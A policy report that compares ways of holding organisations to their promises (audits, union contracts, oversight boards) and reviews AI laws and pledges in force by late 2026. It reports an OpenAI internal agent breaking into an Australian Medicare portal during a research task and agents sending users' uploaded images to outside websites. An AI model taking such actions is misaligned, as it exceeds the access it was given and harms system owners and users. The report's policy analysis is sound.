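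A lower threshold may also lead the company to report people who were writing fiction or describing violent thoughts they would never act on. Without identifying anyone, OpenAI could publish how many accounts its staff reviewed, how many they referred and how many the police considered serious. Outsiders could then see both kinds of error more clearly.

### The breach of an Australian health portal

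In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had been asked to research medical spending, and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive".

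The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct what happened, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
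| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public | 97 |

The documents and later reports date the breach to June. An early Associated Press report, carried in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dated it to July 18, which made the delay seem a month shorter than it was.

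OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for at least part of the first 54 days. It found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and it couldn't have warned anyone before then. The next 29 days are harder to justify, because by then its security team had documented the breach.

OpenAI's own agent had exploited the flaw, but the company sent its warning to an address where members of the public report security weaknesses, and the agency's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI offered to brief the agency and provide evidence. But officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until a technical briefing on September 22, according to ABC News.

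Albanese told Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. Some of the delay occurred within the government, where the warning took nine days to reach Albanese's office. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken a written promise to Australia, because its May framework covered only incidents the law required it to report. A developer can therefore keep every published commitment and still not tell the victim of an incident for weeks. A more useful promise would be to contact the owner of an affected system within a fixed number of days after discovering a breach, through someone the company knows will read the message.

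### People who report problems

Many AI developers offer support forms, feedback buttons or rewards for finding flaws, but there seems to be no published figure for the share of complaints that any large developer answers. Meta publishes responses to its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews decisions about social media posts, but those responses don't show how Meta treats complaints about its AI models.

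A response rate would need careful definition, because a company could answer every complaint within seconds with an automatic acknowledgement. A better measure would include how many complaints a person or a reliable system investigated, how long the investigations took, and how often the company changed something as a result.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting complaints to reveal patterns. People would report their experiences with a particular AI system. Whoever ran the scheme would combine the reports over time and act when enough of them pointed to the same problem. The researchers know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

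Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the algorithm is biased, because one rejection could have many explanations. If a non-profit collected reports from hundreds of applicants, it might discover that the bank was rejecting financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. It could then investigate further or gather evidence for a discrimination case.

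The closest model in medicine is the American system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, but when officials receive more reports than they expect, they can investigate whether the vaccine is responsible.

Existing AI channels do only part of this. Reward programmes usually treat each flaw separately. Public incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they are of little use for learning how one system behaves. Anthropic's Clio software groups similar conversations to show how people use the company's chatbot, but it analyses chats in general, not reports from people who think something went wrong.

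Social media posts can bring a problem to a company's attention, as they did before OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. People shared examples widely because the flattery was easy to notice and often funny. Dai and colleagues point out that a fault may never get the same attention if it affects a small group or doesn't make an entertaining post.

Aggregated reports can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is unless someone also knows how many people used the system without trouble. An organised campaign could also flood the scheme with similar reports. And, as with New York's hiring software, people can't report a system they don't know about.

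The proposal is also better suited to fixing systems than to answering individuals. A company might find a pattern in 500 reports and correct the fault without replying to anyone who sent one. Someone who has lost money or been defamed needs a decision about their own case, so developers would still need a separate process for individual claims.

### What the kept promises have in common

| Promise | How specific it was | Deadline | Verdict |
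|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's parental controls | A list of features | Within a month | Kept |
| Character.AI's end to open-ended chats for minors | One feature to remove | 27 days | Kept |
| OpenAI's notice before retiring GPT-4o in ChatGPT | "Plenty", with no number | None | Partly kept |
| OpenAI's notice to developers using image models | A number of months | Before each shutdown | Revised |
| OpenAI's Media Manager | A tool with a stated purpose | "By 2025" | Disappeared |
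| OpenAI's new standard for police referrals | A lower threshold | None known | Uncheckable |

The two promises that companies clearly kept were about product features that they controlled and users could see. Both were due within a month, while lawsuits and press coverage were still pressuring the companies. Keeping them didn't require solving a hard technical problem, although making the protections work well does.

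Legal pressure alone doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI was also facing copyright lawsuits when it promised Media Manager, but that tool was harder to build and the deadline was many months away. Developers don't always keep precise promises either, as the planned January shutdown shows. But because the promise specified the length of the notice period, customers could spot the problem three months in advance.

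These cases can't provide a success rate, because they are the ones that journalists, politicians and angry users noticed. Kept promises, such as the six months' notice OpenAI gave developers for GPT-5 and o3, rarely make the news, so counting only well-known cases could make developers look less reliable than they are. It could also make them look more reliable, because a company under public pressure has more reason to respond than one dealing with a single unknown person's complaint.

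## Which ways of checking and enforcing have raised compliance?

To find out whether an inspection or audit raised compliance, researchers need to compare companies that faced it with similar ones that didn't, using a measure of compliance that doesn't come from the companies themselves. Most of the records on dams, drugs and pledges lack either the comparison group or the independent measure, but an experiment on factory pollution in India had both.

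### Why auditors misreport

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and sent its figures to the state regulator. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, limited each of its teams to 15 plants a year, and let the regulator withdraw the licence of an auditor that filed false figures.

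*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for a pollution audit, although taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors were apparently skipping some measurements and making up the figures. The regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. The plants went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

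The auditors misreported because the plant was their customer. The plant could choose a firm known to be lenient, make payment depend on the result, and hire another firm the next year if it disliked the figures. An honest auditor would lose business, while one that agreed in advance to pass the plant could skip the laboratory work and charge less. Auditors could lose their licences, but the risk was small because there was so little checking.

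In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. They believe all these markets, including the auditing of company accounts, have the same conflict of interest, though its effects may differ.

### The Gujarat experiment

For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile plants. The researchers chose the half at random, so a later difference between the two groups should come from the new rules and not from the kind of plant in each. The new rules had four parts:

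1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

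Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare two readings from the same chimney or outlet pipe, one of them taken by someone with no reason to please the plant. Their estimates imply the following shares:

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | Gap |
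|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The gap measures how often auditors falsely passed a reading, and the new rules reduced it by 81%.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors placed 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low. The engineers found only 19% in that range.

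The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. If plants had been aiming to stay just under the limit, the engineers' readings would have clustered there, as the auditors' did. An auditor who invents readings can report one just under the limit for any plant, clean or dirty.

The new rules did not end this completely. Auditors still placed 39% of plants in the range just below the dust limit, while the engineers found 14% of plants there.

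Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. They reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at the others. The same firms reported more honestly under the new incentives, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

### Whether honest audits reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. In the test of how much oxygen the waste in a plant's water will use up, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams a litre, so a fall of 0.21 would be about 43 milligrams. The legal limit was 30 milligrams a litre for plants that discharged straight into the environment.

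The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Several very dirty plants under the old rules also made the difference larger. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but generally not by enough to comply. This is probably because the regulator rarely took tough action against plants slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest audit. When its inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power or water in under 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over, it did so in more than 70%.

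The experiment is therefore good evidence for independent auditing backed by a regulator that acts on the results, but much weaker evidence for independent auditing alone. Under New York's law on hiring algorithms, for example, an employer can publish a bad result without facing a penalty.

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers did not assign it at random. They also found signs that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules when the engineers had recently re-checked another of the auditors' clients.

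The parts probably depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay and keep inventing figures. Re-checks would do less good if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would still win customers.

The new rules did not clearly change how many plants submitted audits. In both groups, roughly 30% submitted none in a given year, often because they said the law didn't cover them.

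Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including extra monitoring and pollution controls, and brought about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They call both figures tentative, partly because they counted what plants spent on pollution-control equipment but not the cost of running it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

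### A contract with the workers' unions

In Gujarat, the people living downstream had no part in the audits. Garment workers in Bangladesh gained a more direct role after the Rana Plaza factory complex collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,138 of them. That year clothing companies set up two programmes to make their suppliers' factories safer. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2017), a group of mostly European brands launched the Bangladesh Accord with global and Bangladeshi trade unions and other non-profits. North American retailers formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety with non-profits, unions and the American and Bangladeshi governments.

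The Accord was unusual because the unions signed it as parties to a contract. A brand that ignored its duties was breaking an agreement with the workers' representatives, who could demand that it comply. The two sides could take unresolved disputes to arbitration, where a tribunal makes a binding decision instead of a court. The current version, the Bangladesh Safety Agreement, is also a legally binding agreement between brands and unions, according to the International Accord, the wider agreement it belongs to.

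The process begins with an independent inspection. According to the International Accord, fire engineers check the exits, fire doors and alarms, and structural engineers compare the building with its design drawings and check how the factory limits the weight on each floor. The factory then receives a repair plan with deadlines. Anyone can look up a factory's inspection report and repair plan on the Accord's *Bangladesh Factories* page, so a worker or a journalist can see which repairs are late.

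A factory that refuses to make the repairs can lose orders from all the participating brands. Its owner might replace one foreign customer fairly easily, but not dozens at once. Nearly 250 brands and retailers had joined one programme or the other within five years of the collapse, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The Alliance used the same threat. Factories that didn't comply with either programme could not work with its member companies, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*.

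### How many repairs the factories made

Both programmes began slowly. Three years after the collapse, factories had completed just 2 of the Accord's 1,667 repair plans and 24 of the Alliance's, according to *Three years after Rana Plaza*, by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The Center found that factory owners seemed unable or unwilling to pay the full cost, and that the brands were reluctant to share it.

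The later figures are much higher.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Repair plans completed after three years | 2 of 1,667 | 24 (3% of its factories) |
| Later progress on repairs | 81% | 93% |
| Factories that had finished by then | 107, counting all repairs from the first inspection | 428, counting all "material" repairs in the first plan |
| What happened to the programme | Signatories renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2023 | It closed in December 2018 |

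The Accord's later figures come from one of its quarterly reports, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. The Alliance's 93% comes from its final report, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. The Alliance's count of finished factories comes from Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete*.

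These figures can't show that a company-led programme works better than a contract with unions, even though the Alliance seems to have done better. Each programme reported on itself, and the Accord's 81% includes repairs that factories said they had made but inspectors had not yet verified. The Alliance counted a factory as finished once it had made the "material" repairs, while the Accord counted every repair identified at the first inspection. The Accord also had about twice as many factories, and factories were not randomly assigned to the two programmes.

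The rates could also rise because a programme expels factories that have made few repairs, which raises the average for the rest without making any building safer. The expelled factories may keep working for other customers.

An overall repair rate can also hide the most dangerous problems. A factory that has fixed 19 of 20 faults scores 95%, even if the remaining fault is a locked gate across the fire exit. Hepburn, who examined what the brands could do next, reports that about half of the structural problems at Accord factories had not been fixed as the Accord and the Alliance neared their planned end in June 2018, and that many of these repairs were more than two years late.

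Campaigners urging brands to renew the Accord pointed to similar gaps. Their appeal, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Why All Companies Sourcing Apparel from Bangladesh Should Join the 2018 Accord*, said that 60% of factories had not finished installing proper fire detection and prevention systems. It also said that 34%, possibly including some of the same factories, had no plan for managing the weight on their floors, an obvious concern after the Rana Plaza collapse.

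The Accord later changed how it measures progress. Since January 2026, the inspection body, the RMG Sustainability Council, has published quarterly figures that show certain life-saving repairs separately from the overall rate. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) does this for fire, electrical, structural and boiler safety. Readers can now check whether a factory programme with a good average still has dangerous buildings, but they can't compare the new rates directly with the old ones.

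### Whether the contract made factories safer

Deaths are a better measure of safety than repairs. Christie Miedema of the Clean Clothes Campaign, a workers' rights group, told Devex that factory fires killed 414 workers in Bangladesh between 2006 and 2009, about 100 a year. In the five years after Rana Plaza, safety problems in garment factories killed about 40, or eight a year.

That is a very large fall, and the programmes probably contributed to it. But a single disaster can dominate such figures, and Miedema compared deaths in fires with deaths from safety problems generally. Besides changing the brands' contracts, Rana Plaza also brought international pressure, labour law reforms and foreign money. The NYU Center identified more than $280 million in commitments to the garment sector, mostly from sources other than the brands.

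The Bangladeshi government also ran a repair programme for other factories, which the Clean Clothes Campaign describes. Comparing those factories with the Accord's could help show what the contract added, but the comparison would need to account for the possibility that factories in the government programme had different customers and less money for repairs.

*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) credits the Accord's success to a design that gave workers' representatives real power over how the programme ran and held brands responsible for the effects of their buying practices. It contrasts that success with the limited progress elsewhere in the industry. Building safety improved much more than workers' freedom to organise. Workers registered 228 new unions between mid-2013 and the end of 2014, but the government then began rejecting more applications.

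The Alliance's record makes it harder to credit the unions for the repairs. If the two repair rates are roughly comparable, the threat of losing orders, which both programmes used, may have mattered more. The contract with the unions may have done more to keep the Accord going than to get factories repaired. The Alliance closed after five years, leaving a follow-up scheme for worker training, while the Accord's brands and unions have repeatedly renewed their agreement and still publish factory inspections.

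### A duty to answer in public

Meta has accepted a much weaker duty, to answer criticism of how it runs Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its Oversight Board began work in 2020 with academics, journalists and other public figures as members. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on particular posts. When the Board recommends a change to Meta's general rules, the company promises only to consider it and reply publicly within 60 days, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026).

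The Board considers that Meta has kept its promise to reply. In Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, it also credits the company with having implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. That percentage depends on a generous definition of "implemented". The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a more detailed count, as of August 18, 2025:

| Outcome | Recommendations | Share |
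|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence shows that Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already did it, but published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after studying whether it was feasible | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta left it out of its reply or reframed it | 26 | 8% |
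| Total | 315 | 100% |

Outsiders can confirm from published information that Meta carried out 19% of the recommendations in full, and 34% at least in part. The Board's figure of about three quarters also includes recommendations that Meta was still working on and those for which it had published no proof. Some of that work may be real, but outsiders can't confirm it.

Meta's own count is higher still. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), by the end of 2025 the company had committed to implement, or to explore implementing, 80% of 326 recommendations. Meta would keep a commitment to explore a recommendation even if it then rejected the idea. Of the 89 recommendations listed in the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta had completed 21, was working on 49, classed 17 as long-term and planned no further updates on two.

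Meta's record of implementing the Board's recommendations is improving. The Board found published proof that Meta had fully implemented 15 more recommendations than at the time of its previous annual report, and partly implemented 17 more. But the number that Meta left out or reframed also rose by ten. The Board's separate category for such replies is useful because a company can meet a 60-day deadline by answering a slightly different question.

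### Who checks Meta's answers

The Oversight Board has its own data team and doesn't accept Meta's word as proof. *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains that the Board sorts Meta's progress into categories that separate what Meta has shown with published evidence from what it has only claimed, a kind of record that most AI pledges lack.

Checking whether a change helped users is harder. According to Meta's *Tracking impact*, the company mainly uses its own data for this, and the Board independently assesses only some of the changes. For example, Meta reported faster replies to a network of non-profits and researchers that flag dangerous posts. It resolved 81% of their cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier, while receiving four times as much material.

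The Board has used public data to test one change itself. It had persuaded Meta to stop removing almost every post that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to refer to people the company considers dangerous. Among posts with more than 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word then rose by 19.5%. The Board had expected an increase, but it compared only the months before and after the change, so news events could explain some of the rise.

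The Oversight Board recommended that Meta send more specific notices to users whose posts it restricts at a government's request. Afterward, the rate at which users received notices rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta measured this itself and did not compare it with what would have happened without the recommendation.

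These results suggest that a public reply can lead to real changes, particularly when the request is specific. They don't show how many of the changes Meta would have made anyway. One of the Board's categories combines recommendations that Meta says it has carried out with work it was already doing.

Meta had to reply to the Board, but it could also make large changes without asking it. In January 2025, the company cut fact-checking and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Board criticised it for acting "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The Board could ask Meta to assess the harm but could not reverse the policy. By that December, the Board had acknowledged frustrations in its work, according to the headline of Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations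 in oversight work*.

Very few users get an answer from the Board itself. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. A decision can help many people if it leads Meta to change a rule, but the Board can't replace an ordinary complaints process.

The arrangement is also expensive and depends on money from the company it oversees. The Board says Meta contributed $30 million in 2024 to help fund it through 2027. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) describes the same commitment as at least $30 million a year for three years. The members have some protection because Meta can't take back money it has put into the Board's trust, but they need Meta's agreement for each new round of funding.

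### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Regulators can't inspect every factory often, so some encourage companies to look for, report and fix their own violations. Companies that promise to do this may get gentler treatment in return. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short have studied which companies follow through.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short) found that American industrial sites that committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of these sites. But both effects appeared only at sites with clean records, and the study found no evidence that the commitment reduced toxic releases at sites with a history of violations. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every company that made the commitment would therefore take the greatest risk with those that had the worst records.

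*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies were more likely to follow through on promises to regulate themselves if regulators were watching them closely, or if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Companies with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

Differences in motivation may explain why threats went with weaker follow-through. A company that signs up only to escape a penalty may have little interest in the promise once the threat has passed, while a company that volunteers may already want to improve. The finding compares companies in different situations, so it doesn't show that threatening a particular company would make it behave worse.

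Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* summarises the research as showing that, for this kind of promise, monitoring by regulators (their "watchful eyes") matters more than their threats (their "shaking fists"). Short adds that campaigners can also help by watching companies. That is encouraging for groups that track AI developers' commitments, although a campaigner reading a company's website sees far less than an inspector who can enter a plant.

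Short and Toffel argue that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement, and the Gujarat experiment supports them, since the plants that cleaned up were those most likely to face closure or lose their power supply. Penalties also depend on surveillance, because a regulator that threatens large fines without looking for violations would have little reason to impose them. Close surveillance would probably lose its influence over time if the regulator never acted on what it found.

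### The designs compared

The costs in the table are not directly comparable, because some are for one factory and others are for a whole programme. The table includes the FDA's formal notices about missing trial results and the chemical industry's Responsible Care certificates because they show how a check can fail to spread or fail to change results.

| Design | How it works | Measured effect | Strength of the evidence | Cost |
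|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors chosen and paid by the plant (Gujarat's old rules) | The plant can replace an auditor that reports bad results | Auditors passed 29 points more readings than the engineers did | Strong evidence of failure, from repeat measurements | About $480 per audit |
| Independent auditors (Gujarat's new rules) | Random assignment, fixed pay from a central fund, re-checks and a bonus for accuracy | 81% fewer false passes; average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations | Strong for the whole package in Gujarat, from a randomised experiment | About $1,300 per plant, including some pollution controls |
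| Binding contract with unions (Bangladesh Accord) | Public inspections, arbitration and loss of orders | 81% of repairs reported or verified | Weak on cause, because many other things changed after Rana Plaza | No total; factories bore much of the repair cost |
| Company-led safety programme (Alliance) | Inspections and loss of orders | 93% of repairs, by its own count | Weak on cause, for the same reason | No total; factories bore much of the repair cost |
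| Duty to answer publicly (Oversight Board) | Meta must reply within 60 days, and the Board tracks what it does | Published evidence of full or partial action on 34% of recommendations | Weak on cause, with no comparison company | At least $30 million committed in 2024 |
| Close surveillance of companies that police themselves | Regulators keep watching after the company makes its promise | Better follow-through; fewer toxic releases only at sites with clean records | Moderate, from comparisons without random assignment | Not estimated; requires inspectors |
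| Formal notices about missing trial results (FDA) | The regulator names a sponsor and threatens a fine | The first sponsors to receive notices complied, but thousands of other trials stayed overdue | Weak, from a handful of chosen cases | Not estimated; low for each notice |
| Certificates for management practices (Responsible Care) | An outside firm checks that the company has the required procedures | No discernible effect on emissions or accidents | Moderate, from comparisons without random assignment | Not estimated; members pay for certification |

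## Which of these designs now bind AI developers?

As of December 2026, California and the European Union can fine a large AI developer that neglects its legal duties after releasing a model. New York and Illinois will be able to do so from January 1, 2027, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. These laws deal mainly with severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and offer little to a person whom a chatbot has defamed.

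### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026). The state can now fine them for ignoring these frameworks, which used to be only promises.

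Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish a report before they release or modify a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. If a developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It can still weaken its promises, but it can't legally make a material change without disclosing it, as many developers did in the revisions Zhu traced.

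A developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators limited some categories in the definition to incidents that cause harm. An agent that breaks into a website without injuring anyone, as OpenAI's did in Australia, may therefore not qualify.

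The victim of an incident may learn nothing from these reports, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. The Office must begin publishing anonymised yearly reports by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Those should show what kinds of incidents developers reported, but probably not which company was responsible.

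The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen, down from $10 million in an earlier draft of the bill. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, so that office would have to take up the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers before it could lead to one. The law also bans false or misleading statements about severe risks, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

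### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn Australia after its security team recorded the Medicare breach. A 72-hour limit would have applied only if the breach met the legal definition, and it would have required OpenAI to warn a regulator, not the website's owner.

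New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The law firm Davis Polk says the office shares enforcement with the state's attorney general. The office can also write detailed rules, which could help clarify the law's vague wording. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

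Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they have complied with the law and to assess their internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a significant change from companies reporting on themselves.

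According to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the results.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a rule against owning shares in the client doesn't remove the auditor's conflict of interest. The same arrangement led auditors in Gujarat to pass plants that exceeded pollution limits. Illinois could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors and re-checking their work, as the Gujarat experiment did.

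The audit will also only be as strict as the promises it covers. If a framework commits a company to "appropriate" monitoring, an honest auditor may have to accept almost any monitoring as compliance.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

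The Act's strictest duties fall on developers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". These developers must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU duties apply regardless of what a developer has promised, whereas in California a developer's main duty after release is to follow a framework it wrote itself.

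A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the duties into more specific steps. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show this in some other way. Signatories to the chapter on safety agree to monitor their models after release and to send a first report on a serious incident within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved:

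- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Unlike the White House and Seoul pledges, the Code also covers complaints from creators. Signatories to its copyright chapter agree to name a contact for rightsholders and to deal with their complaints within a reasonable time. The chapter doesn't set a number of days, but an illustrator who gets no reply from a signatory can point to the commitment. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it isn't covered.

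The Commission can choose who evaluates a model, as in the Gujarat reform, by appointing independent experts. If the result is bad, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. But it doesn't have to do either, and by December 2026 its enforcement powers had been in effect for only four months. For routine checks under the Code, developers choose their own outside evaluators.

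### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. An outside auditor would be new for some of them. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire one and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may have to start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

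The deadline makes this promise much easier to test than the White House commitments of 2023. By January, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. The auditor's conclusions will be harder to find out, because under the accord they go to a committee of the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to publish them.

The White House has since made firmer demands. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that in October the White House AI task force announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix them, after Anthropic used government systems in a way the task force called "fraudulent".

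### How a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

American regulators can also hold a developer to statements that no AI law covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any business that treats consumers unfairly or deceives them. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the agency's usual tests could apply to AI safety.

A company deceives consumers if its claims or omissions are likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to them. It must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Suppose a developer tells a hospital that its agents work in an "isolated" environment. If the developer has never tested the isolation, or knows that agents have escaped, the FTC could treat that description as deceptive even though no law required the developer to isolate the agents.

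The test for unfairness is harder to meet. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. General worries about advanced AI aren't enough. OpenAI provided a more concrete example in September, when it disclosed that its agents had sent data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Even there, it would still be arguable whether the injury was substantial.

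A pledge signed at a summit may give the FTC a weaker case than a sales brochure would, because fewer customers rely on it when choosing a product. Vague promises are also hard for the FTC to enforce, because it would struggle to show that they were false.

Facebook's case shows how an ordinary promise can become a legal duty. In 2011 the FTC alleged that the company had broken its privacy promises to users. Facebook settled and accepted an order that included regular outside assessments for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The penalty came eight years after the allegation, so enforcing promises this way can be powerful but slow.

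On September 30, 2026, one day after the White House Accord was signed, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The inquiry had begun that summer. On October 14, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands that were each more than 50 pages long. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

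According to Curi's source, the FTC asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. With both, the agency could compare what a company told its customers with what the company knew at the time, which outside researchers who rely on published documents can't do. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify. It had not accused either company of breaking the law, and an investigation may end without a case.

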